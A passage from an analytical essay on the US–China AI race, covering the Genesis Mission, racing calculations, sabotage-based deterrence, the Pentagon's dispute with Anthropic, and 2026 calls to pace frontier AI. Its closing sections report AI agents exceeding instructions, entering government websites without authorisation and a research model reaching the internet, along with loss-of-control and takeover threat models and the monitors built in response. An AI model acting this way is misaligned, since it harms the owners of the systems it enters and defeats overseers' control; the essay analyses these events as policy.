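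The Genesis Mission's $5 billion is also modest by wartime standards. Several federal agencies are contributing, according to *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026). The share of American GDP spent on the Manhattan Project in 1944 would equal roughly $120 billion a year today.

The department chose its first projects in July 2026, from applicants in all 50 states, and listed national security among their purposes, along with energy and basic science (*Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026). In October it announced 12 larger awards totalling $159 million, bringing the number of projects to 297. One will simulate a fusion device, another will build a bigger database of RNA structures, and a third will help run particle accelerators. The title of that announcement, *Energy Department Announces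 New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), uses "Super Intelligence" in the government's newer sense of AI in general, not in Aschenbrenner's sense.

The Genesis Mission's laboratories, data and contracts could still be useful if the government later decided to build superintelligence itself. The government would then have to choose between speed and security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that data centres built with today's equipment might contain Chinese "trojan horses", and that moving the supply chains to the United States would take years. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes seven safety features for a government-run project, on the grounds that private companies now develop AI with little oversight.

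### Would the winner dominate?

The case for a national project depends on the winner gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The Gulf War is a weak precedent for such an advantage because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. A country trying to dominate China or Russia would have to be able to prevent nuclear retaliation.

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could neutralise a rival's nuclear forces. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage them, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors to shoot down the remaining missiles. But according to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that a nuclear power could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. They also cite sceptics who point out that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production.

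An attacker would also need to be almost certain that the attack would succeed, without ever having tried it. One surviving submarine could destroy several cities. It is therefore doubtful that a lead of a few months would be decisive, since the leader would have to design new weapons, build them in large numbers and deploy them before the rival caught up. A lead of several years is harder to dismiss if AI compresses decades of research.

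Even a false belief in a decisive advantage could be dangerous. A government that thought it had a one-in-five chance of being permanently dominated might race or attack to prevent it.

### Weighing a lead against a catastrophe

The argument for putting the race first makes the most sense as a claim about odds. A Chinese lead might be less terrible than extinction but much more likely, and racing might prevent it while adding only a little risk of catastrophe. Proponents sometimes speak as if national security should outrank catastrophic risk, but taken literally this makes little sense, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would destroy the nation too.

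A simple calculation shows when this would be right. Suppose the United States values its own lead at 1, a catastrophe at 0 and a rival's lead at r. If it holds back, it has a 0.5 chance of leading and the chance of catastrophe is 0.05. If it races, its chance of leading rises to 0.8 and the chance of catastrophe rises to 0.15. The chances of leading apply if there is no catastrophe, so the expected values are

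Racing: 0.85 × (0.8 + 0.2r) = 0.68 + 0.17r

Holding back: 0.95 × (0.5 + 0.5r) = 0.475 + 0.475r

Racing is better only if r is below 0.205/0.305, or about 0.67. This means that the loss from having a Chinese lead instead of an American one must be at least about a third as large as the loss from having a catastrophe instead of an American lead.

| Value of a rival's lead (r) | Racing | Holding back | Racing is better if its risk of catastrophe is below |
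|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 41% |
| 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 21% |
| 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 15% |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 8% |

The numbers are invented, but they show that the case for racing is not absurd. In this example, someone who thinks a Chinese lead would be half as good as an American one (r = 0.5) should race, even though racing triples the risk of catastrophe, but someone who thinks it would be 90% as good (r = 0.9) should not.

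Reasonable people could disagree widely about r. Those who care about future generations might put it close to 1, because people could still improve a world led by China but could not recover from extinction. Aschenbrenner fears a permanent dictatorship, which would lower r. He would also object to the risk of 0.15, since he wants to use part of the lead to improve safety. If that brought the risk back to 0.05, racing would be better at any r below 1.

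The calculation treats China's behaviour as fixed, but an American crash programme might cause China to start one of its own. Suppose each racer adds ten percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, and two racers are equally likely to win. The expected value for the United States is then 0.75 × (0.5 + 0.5r) if both race and 0.95 × (0.5 + 0.5r) if neither does. Provoking a race would therefore leave it worse off at any r from 0 to 1, with five times the risk and no better chance of leading. When r is 0.5, a 26% chance of provoking China is enough to cancel the benefit of racing.

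China might instead be racing already. If the United States then held back, it would have only a 0.2 chance of leading, and China's programme alone would create a risk of 0.15. Holding back would have an expected value of 0.85 × (0.2 + 0.8r), and racing would again be better if r were below 0.67. Someone with a low r should therefore want to know whether China would race anyway or only in response. China had not pooled its chips by May 2026, which suggests that an American crash programme could prompt it to start racing.

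### *The Manhattan Trap*

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. They reach this conclusion by accepting two assumptions that the race's supporters make and working out what else would follow. The assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about survival.

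An American project to reach superintelligence first would make war more likely, because a nuclear-armed rival would see it as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid this, and none helps the United States much. The rival might not have noticed what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no need to race it. The United States might keep its progress secret, but the data centres would be too big to hide. Or the rival might think it could still win, in which case the race would be close and nobody would have time for safety. Spying creates a similar problem, because China would erase the American lead if it could steal the technology and would have more reason to attack if it couldn't.

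Loss of control also becomes more likely. To give a decisive advantage, a system would have to outclass every rival's army and AI at once. Katzke and Futerman think this would require extremely rapid improvement, which would leave very little time to develop ways of controlling the system.

They also warn that a superintelligence able to dominate other countries would let the few people who controlled it dominate their own country. This risk lowers the value of an American lead. If that lead were worth 0.75 instead of 1, racing would be better in the calculation above only if r were below 0.5.

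Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. If a lone racer gets 2 and the state it beats gets 0, a state should hold back as long as it is at least 11% sure that its rival will. But Aschenbrenner would dispute the 2, because he thinks winning alone would be the best outcome for the United States. If winning alone were worth 12, each state would race whatever the other did.

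Another of their examples shows how easily a government could decide to build superintelligence. In it, the United States thinks its own superintelligence has a 10% chance of escaping control. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does nothing, and it considers that outcome as bad as losing control of its own. So it builds one. An agreement could prevent this only by making the 20% much smaller.

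The argument is weakest where its parts depend on one another. A country might gain a decisive advantage by pulling ahead gradually, which would leave more time for safety. Katzke and Futerman think this is unlikely, partly because rivals would see it coming and attack or steal the technology. If rivals were slow to act, a gradual lead would be possible and the link between a decisive advantage and loss of control would be weaker. Katzke and Futerman are also confident that each side could monitor the other, because a project would need enormous data centres. They concede in a footnote that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or train with far fewer chips.

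Their argument applies only to a deliberate race to superintelligence, not to seeking a general lead in technology, which they described in December 2024 as the main American aim at the time.

### Two papers against racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of a race would gain a decisive advantage over the losers, partly because spies could copy the winner's work. They also think racing would make nuclear war more likely and leave less time for safety research. In their view, international cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence, could achieve most of what racing is supposed to achieve, with far less danger.

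The point about spies is stronger than it first appears, because if a Chinese lead would be as short-lived as an American one, falling behind would do less harm and r would be higher. But the comparison is too generous to cooperation, since it weighs the risks of a real race against the benefits of an agreement that nobody has reached. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that better algorithms may eventually let many more people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, which would make any agreement harder to enforce.

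In October 2026, the two of them developed the argument further with the political scientist Matthew Rendall in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They list three risks: the United States could lose the race, start a war, or, along with everyone else, lose control of AI.

The risk of losing a race is unlikely to dissuade someone who thinks the United States will lose if it doesn't race. That risk is a good reason not to race only if China is not yet racing and an American sprint would make it start, as Rendall and colleagues believe.

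Their discussion of war includes careful caveats that weaken their own case. They explain that because AI is hard to measure, both sides could enter a crisis expecting to win. They add that Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a likely place for a war to start. But they doubt that a government would attack a nuclear power over research that looked harmless, and think many leaders would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They still do not rule out an attack, because the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

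On loss of control, they cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. That is a reason for concern, though such AI might not succeed in gaining power. The survey also doesn't measure how much of the danger comes from racing, which the calculation needs.

Rendall and colleagues are most convincing about Aschenbrenner's plan. The plan requires China to do nothing while the United States pulls ahead, and then to accept American terms. It also requires an American government that wants to use its lead to improve safety. Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want. Trump's rejection of a slowdown supports their view, though his administration had proposed testing frontier models for weapons risks.

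### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang take a third position in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the AI company Scale AI. According to Nusca (2025), in *Alarms sound over a 'Manhattan Project' for superintelligent AI*, they oppose a government-backed push for AGI. They expect rivals would not wait passively for the United States to gain permanent control over them, but they don't rely on trust or a treaty either.

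"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to dominate the world through AI, and that this threat should deter states from trying. It calls the situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A rival could start by spying and secretly corrupting a training run, then move to open cyberattacks on power supplies or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centre. The paper also proposes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and investing in American chipmaking, so the United States would go on competing without making a bid for dominance.

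If the threat worked, racing would no longer raise a country's chance of leading from 0.5 to 0.8, so in the calculation above it would only add risk. However, the comparison with nuclear weapons is loose.

| | Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| What it is meant to prevent | A nuclear attack | A project that could give one state dominance |
| When the other side acts | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
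| What tells it to act | Missiles in flight or explosions | Intelligence about work inside a laboratory |
| What the offender loses | Its cities | A training run or a data centre |

Sabotage has more in common with past attacks on nuclear programmes. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq went on to build a larger and more secret programme. The Stuxnet computer worm, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, broke many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. Both attacks delayed the programmes they targeted but did not end them, and neither Iraq nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

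Critics doubt that states could detect a bid for dominance in time, because satellite images can show a data centre but not a better algorithm. Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on espionage for this, and suggest that states could also agree to inspections in which AI checks a site without revealing its secrets. But they also want AI companies to guard their models better against theft, which could make espionage harder. A rival government might still be able to spy on companies with enough security to keep out criminals, but it would not be able to spy on a project with the security Aschenbrenner wants. Such a project could therefore alarm China more than today's poorly secured companies do.

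It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. The clearest threshold in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research by themselves and each generation quickly builds a better one. The paper calls for the great powers to discuss in advance which projects they would attack and how. But AI already does part of the research at leading companies, and its share could grow for years without an obvious point at which human researchers are no longer needed. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in April 2025 that the scheme would need changes before it could deter anyone. A vague threshold is more dangerous here than in nuclear deterrence, because the rival has to act before it knows whether the other side has crossed it.

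The most serious objection is that sabotage could lead to war. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney responded with *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), and Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND examined the risks of preventive attack in the same year. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that states can limit the danger by starting with the mildest steps, making the later ones clear beforehand, and building data centres far from cities. They can fairly add that a frightened rival might attack with or without their strategy, so agreeing on some rules first is better.

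Those precautions would help most with minor sabotage early on. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks alone would stop a determined project, and a country that expected them would keep copies of its models and spare computing power elsewhere. The rival would then have to choose between bombing a nuclear-armed country's data centres and letting the project finish. It would be choosing when it believed it was about to lose its independence for good, and a government in that position is least likely to limit itself to the next step on an agreed list.

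## Military AI and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The phrase "arms race" is most likely to be accurate when it describes competition in weapons. Armed forces use AI to find targets, steer drones and plan operations, and these uses are clearly military. It is harder to show that rival states are building up military AI unusually fast, or that each is doing so because of the other.

### The spending test

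Introducing an article by Heather Roff of the University of Cambridge, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) wrote that she considered the phrase "arms race" inaccurate and "potentially dangerous". It also noted that AI is many technologies, most of them probably not military.

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, who had earlier worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, agreed with Roff and added a way to measure an arms race. He used a definition from Michael Wallace, whose 1979 research linked arms races to war. Under that definition, two comparable rivals must both raise military spending abnormally fast at the same time, under pressure from each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4–5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10% and sometimes as high as 25%.

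Scharre thought the United States and China arguably met all of Wallace's conditions except the one on spending. He cited an estimate that the Pentagon had spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. Private companies were spending far more, but mostly not on weapons.

That figure showed that AI was not straining the Pentagon's finances, but it did not measure how fast the United States was arming. A small share of a budget can grow quickly, and it can buy enough cheap weapons to change a military balance.

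Scharre later told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that AI made up roughly 1% of the US defence budget, and he called the contest an "adoption competition". The Pentagon's request for fiscal 2026 suggests a similar share, with $13.4 billion out of about $1 trillion for autonomy and autonomous systems. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon reportedly asked for about $54 billion for drones and autonomous warfare, out of $1.5 trillion. That is still under 4%, and Congress may provide less. But even if the two figures do not cover quite the same things, a request that roughly quadruples in a year is abnormal growth, and Scharre's 2021 verdict can no longer be assumed to hold for the United States.

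Much less is known about China, whose government does not publish what it spends on military AI. Researchers at Georgetown University estimated in 2021, from published contracts, that the Chinese armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on it. Secret contracts would add to that. China's official defence budget grew by 7.2% in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, faster than Wallace's normal rate but below his threshold for an arms race. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the armed forces displayed uncrewed aircraft, underwater drones and four-legged robots. Because the government chose what to display, the parade is weak evidence of how many of these machines it has or how well they work.

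Russia easily passes the growth test. Its military spending rose by an estimated 38% in 2024, and President Vladimir Putin said its forces had received more than 1.5 million drones that year. Most were small aircraft steered by a pilot, though some can now attack without explicit human permission. Russia and Ukraine also react to each other's drones within months or even weeks, which makes them the clearest case of action and reaction in military AI. But they are at war, and Huntington reserved the term "arms race" for peacetime build-ups. Their example shows how fast such a contest can move, but not whether the United States and China are in one.

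### Faster wars and skipped tests

Scharre thought military AI could be dangerous even without an arms race. He described a security dilemma in which each side automates more of its forces because it fears the other will react faster. Eventually commanders might be unable to follow or stop a battle. He compared this to stock markets, where automated trading has contributed to sudden crashes. States at war have no equivalent of the regulators who can halt trading.

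He also feared that armed forces would skip tests to field a system first. His example was the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Four crashes during its development killed 30 American service members. Under pressure to keep to schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition that later caused a crash killing 19 of them. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, so the pressure arose without a foreign rival. Belief in a race would add to such pressures.

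### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to become an "AI-first" force. In the strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026), he described military AI as a race for the foreseeable future and used the phrase "AI arms race" in a passage on equipment standards. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he wrote that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

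Hegseth did not define alignment. Lawfare takes him to mean alignment between humans and AI, the usual sense of the word. The sentence comes in a passage about how quickly offices adopt new systems, so he may also have meant coordination within the department. He gave no evidence for the comparison, and he applied it to military AI in general, though it might be true of a program that drafts memos and false of one that selects targets.

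Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. One of seven leading projects would develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". He listed testing, certification, contracting and hiring among the "blockers" that slow the department down, and created a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

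Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that this measures success by the rate of adoption instead of by reliability. That is slightly unfair, since Hegseth also asked for measures of how much each system helps a mission, and an unreliable system should score badly on those. But those measures would reveal a fault only after people had begun using the system, whereas the Osprey's missing tests were meant to reveal faults beforehand.

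The memorandum is oddly incomplete as evidence of an arms race. In the public text, Hegseth wrote of "adversaries" and "the enemy" but did not name China or any other country, or mention a foreign programme that the United States had to match. The classified annexes may do so. The public reasons he gave for the hurry were the pace of American companies and the wish to stay ahead.

### Two limits on Claude

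In the memorandum, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. The order escalated an existing disagreement with Anthropic.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out what followed. Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than its commercial customers, allowing it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits or see what the Pentagon was doing with Claude, so it relied on the Pentagon to keep to its contract. In 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance while the limits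 were in place, and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining ones but kept these two. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Anthropic's Dario Amodei and gave him three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

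Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. He also barred anyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March. A day later Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case for it, emailed Amodei about new contract language and said the two sides were "very close".

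### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The California court suspended the measures before it later that month. In April the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having courts manage how the Pentagon gets vital technology during a war. As a result, MeriTalk reported, Anthropic lost its Pentagon work but could still supply other agencies, and defence contractors could use Claude for anything except Pentagon work.

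Both courts have since issued full rulings. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the Washington ruling.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon relied on | A 2010 provision on military purchasing | A 2018 act on supply chain security |
| Was the designation lawful? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
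| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon thought essential |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |

The courts disagreed about motive as well as law. The California court relied heavily on timing, because the only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated three days after Hegseth had announced the result. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. After the company showed that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, the government argued instead that a future version might be "poisoned". The government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. That left the Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic, which was based partly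 on what the company had said to the press.

The majority in Washington gave more weight to practical problems. Stanciuc reports that they noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute had arisen over whether the contract allowed its use in a military operation then under way. The California court had found similar episodes minor. In one, a health agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In another, an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military was using Claude, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

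On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because since 2018 it has overturned three major panel rulings that favoured the executive. The request was still pending in late November, so at the start of December 2026 the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its systems. Under the California ruling, however, it may not stop contractors from doing other business with Anthropic.

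### Who decides how the military uses AI

The government's central argument is that authority over the military belongs with the president, because voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but cannot remove Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and Michael said the company had suggested at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call it in real time to ask for an exception. No commander would want to do that during a battle. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, adds that a supplier's conditions create uncertainty even if the supplier intends no sabotage. The majority in Washington wrote that it was for the president and the secretary "to determine how best to balance the competing risks".

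Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions. It claimed the narrower right to refuse to sell its product for uses it thought unsafe. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Manufacturers commonly say what their products cannot safely do, and the Pentagon would presumably want to know if an aircraft maker thought its plane unfit for a mission.

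The two sides' positions are closer than their insults suggest. Both accepted that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude, and the California court agreed. The government's argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose a supplier that sets no conditions, but a poor reason to forbid a company that makes aircraft parts from using Claude for its payroll, since that use could not have affected any military operation. The California judge found that Hegseth had no legal authority for that ban.

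The D.C. Circuit's ruling is more troubling for suppliers, even though it leaves that ban aside. If refusing a contract term can make a company a security risk, any company that already works with the Pentagon has to consider the consequences of refusing. Anthropic makes this argument in its petition, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic. Supporters of Anthropic's case included retired senior officers and, in a personal capacity, employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google.

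The government's argument also relies heavily on the word "lawful," and the president does not make the law alone. Amodei objected to mass surveillance partly on the grounds that existing law was not written for AI, which can assemble a picture of someone's life from records that an agency may already collect legally. If he is right, a use can be lawful because Congress never considered it. Deferring to the Pentagon then means letting officials decide a question that elected legislators have not answered, though letting Anthropic decide it by contract would be no more democratic.

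### What the dispute says about safety

The dispute produced little evidence about whether Claude can be trusted with weapons. Anthropic based its view on its own training and testing, but the court order gives only the company's conclusions, not its test results. Hegseth did not address whether Claude could be trusted. At the February meeting he praised its "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. Those suppliers' silence does not show that their models are more reliable.

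Both sides relied on the idea that these models are unpredictable. Anthropic gave it as a reason to keep Claude away from lethal autonomous warfare, and two of the three judges in Washington gave it as a reason for the Pentagon to be wary of Claude. Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas said that it "might not work in ways the government wants". But these worries apply equally to the models that would replace Claude. Any model that is too unpredictable to trust when its maker means well is also too unpredictable to fire weapons by itself.

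A clause allowing any lawful use does not address this, because a legal use can still be beyond what a system can do. The Pentagon has other safeguards. It tests each version of Claude before using it, and a directive updated in 2023 called for people to keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. But a defense secretary can rewrite a directive, and Hegseth had already listed testing among the things that hold the department back. In November 2026, the United States and China reached an understanding on human involvement in military decisions, a sign that both governments see some danger here.

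The limit on lethal autonomous warfare is mostly about reliability, so better models and tests could one day make it unnecessary. Reliability is only part of the reason for the limit on surveillance. Amodei warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but he also feared what a government could do with a system that worked perfectly. Better technology would not remove that second concern and would probably strengthen it.

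When speed conflicted with control over a supplier, Hegseth chose control, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that speed matters most. He had demanded the newest models within 30 days, yet the Pentagon ordered the removal of Claude, one of the best, within 180 days. It could have kept Claude for everything Anthropic allowed and bought another model for the two forbidden uses. According to news reports cited by the California court, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, in April.

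Anthropic's refusal probably did little to slow the spread of autonomous weapons. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Amodei dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater" in a message to his staff, though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor. As in the 2013 model, one careful company cannot make a contest safe if a less careful one can take its place. Armed forces have their own reasons to want reliable weapons, but a supplier that voices doubts about its product now risks losing the sale, and perhaps being called a threat to national security. If Congress wrote the two limits into law, they would bind the Pentagon and every supplier.

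## Calls to slow frontier AI in 2026 and the objection that rivals would not stop

In February 2026, the month it refused the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause training unilaterally if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. It had made the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. Under the third version of the policy, Anthropic will delay development if it believes both that it is ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Otherwise, it promises to match or exceed its competitors' precautions and to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

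Anthropic argued that a careful company that stopped alone would let the least careful ones set the pace, and would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not have helped anyone. This argument makes sense if the main danger comes from whichever company is furthest ahead. It is a weaker reason for ignoring faults in Anthropic's own models, because stopping would prevent an accident with those models even if every competitor carried on. The new condition is also hard to meet, because no company is clearly ahead in a close contest, and Anthropic decides for itself whether it is ahead.

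### Amodei's plan to slow everyone down

In the summer of 2026, AI models from several companies broke into outside computer systems during tests. Some researchers resigned and warned the public about AI. In early September, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, as Siddiqui reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026).

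Dario Amodei then published the fullest proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, the summer's incidents had convinced him that a group of AI agents with the same faults but greater abilities could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6–12 months such a group might be able to take over a large share of the computers on the internet.

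By "pacing" he did not mean a halt to training. He wanted companies to take long enough over each advance to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
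2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei had seen little point in a pause when others proposed one in 2023. The models of that time could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so he compared studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He thought an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk, though he did not say how much companies would have to slow down to gain that time.

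Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Its evaluators get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Within a day, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the idea. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to back an international effort to pace AI, according to The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter.

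Critics doubted the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but did not think the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the contest it wanted to slow down and was preparing to go public. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reported, however, that OpenAI had put off its own public offering, saying it would not happen in 2026 while the company continued its safety work.

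Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for Congress that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit to keep AI from taking over AI research completely, and control the pace of frontier AI development more generally. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, took the plan more seriously but complained that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

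### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI had paused some of its work before Amodei's first essay. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and a scoring system rewards its successes. Axios reported both the pause and the company's plan to rewrite its safety rules.

The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, went further. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of its research models gained limited access to the internet. The company had also disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation. It said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

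OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause on 28 September, set out what the company thought such confidence should rest on. It said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a "safety case", a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework. The company resumed training three days after publication.

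OpenAI described the new safeguards in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now takes place without a live internet connection. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). These are specific measures against the fault that caused the pause, but OpenAI both set the conditions for resuming and judged whether it had met them.

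The pauses did little visible competitive harm. OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model was more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI would have faced that decision without any pause in training. The company was also so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, according to Siddiqui. The effect of an 11-day pause would be hard to separate from the effect of that shortage.

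The two pauses together lasted less than four weeks, and the first covered only part of the training, so they are poor evidence of how much a company would lose by giving up the year or two that Amodei wants. But they are a counterexample to one version of the objection about rivals, because when a company's own models are breaking into other people's computers, stopping them is useful whether or not anybody else stops.

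### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

A longer slowdown would need several companies to act together, which may be illegal. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they offer customers, and an agreement to improve their products more slowly looks a lot like one. Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety. The government would have to permit the discussions but not join them. Altman replied that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver before working on safety.

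Four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September, less than a week after the exchange. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that they accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development at paying customers' expense. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's request for a waiver and Altman's refusal to wait for one.

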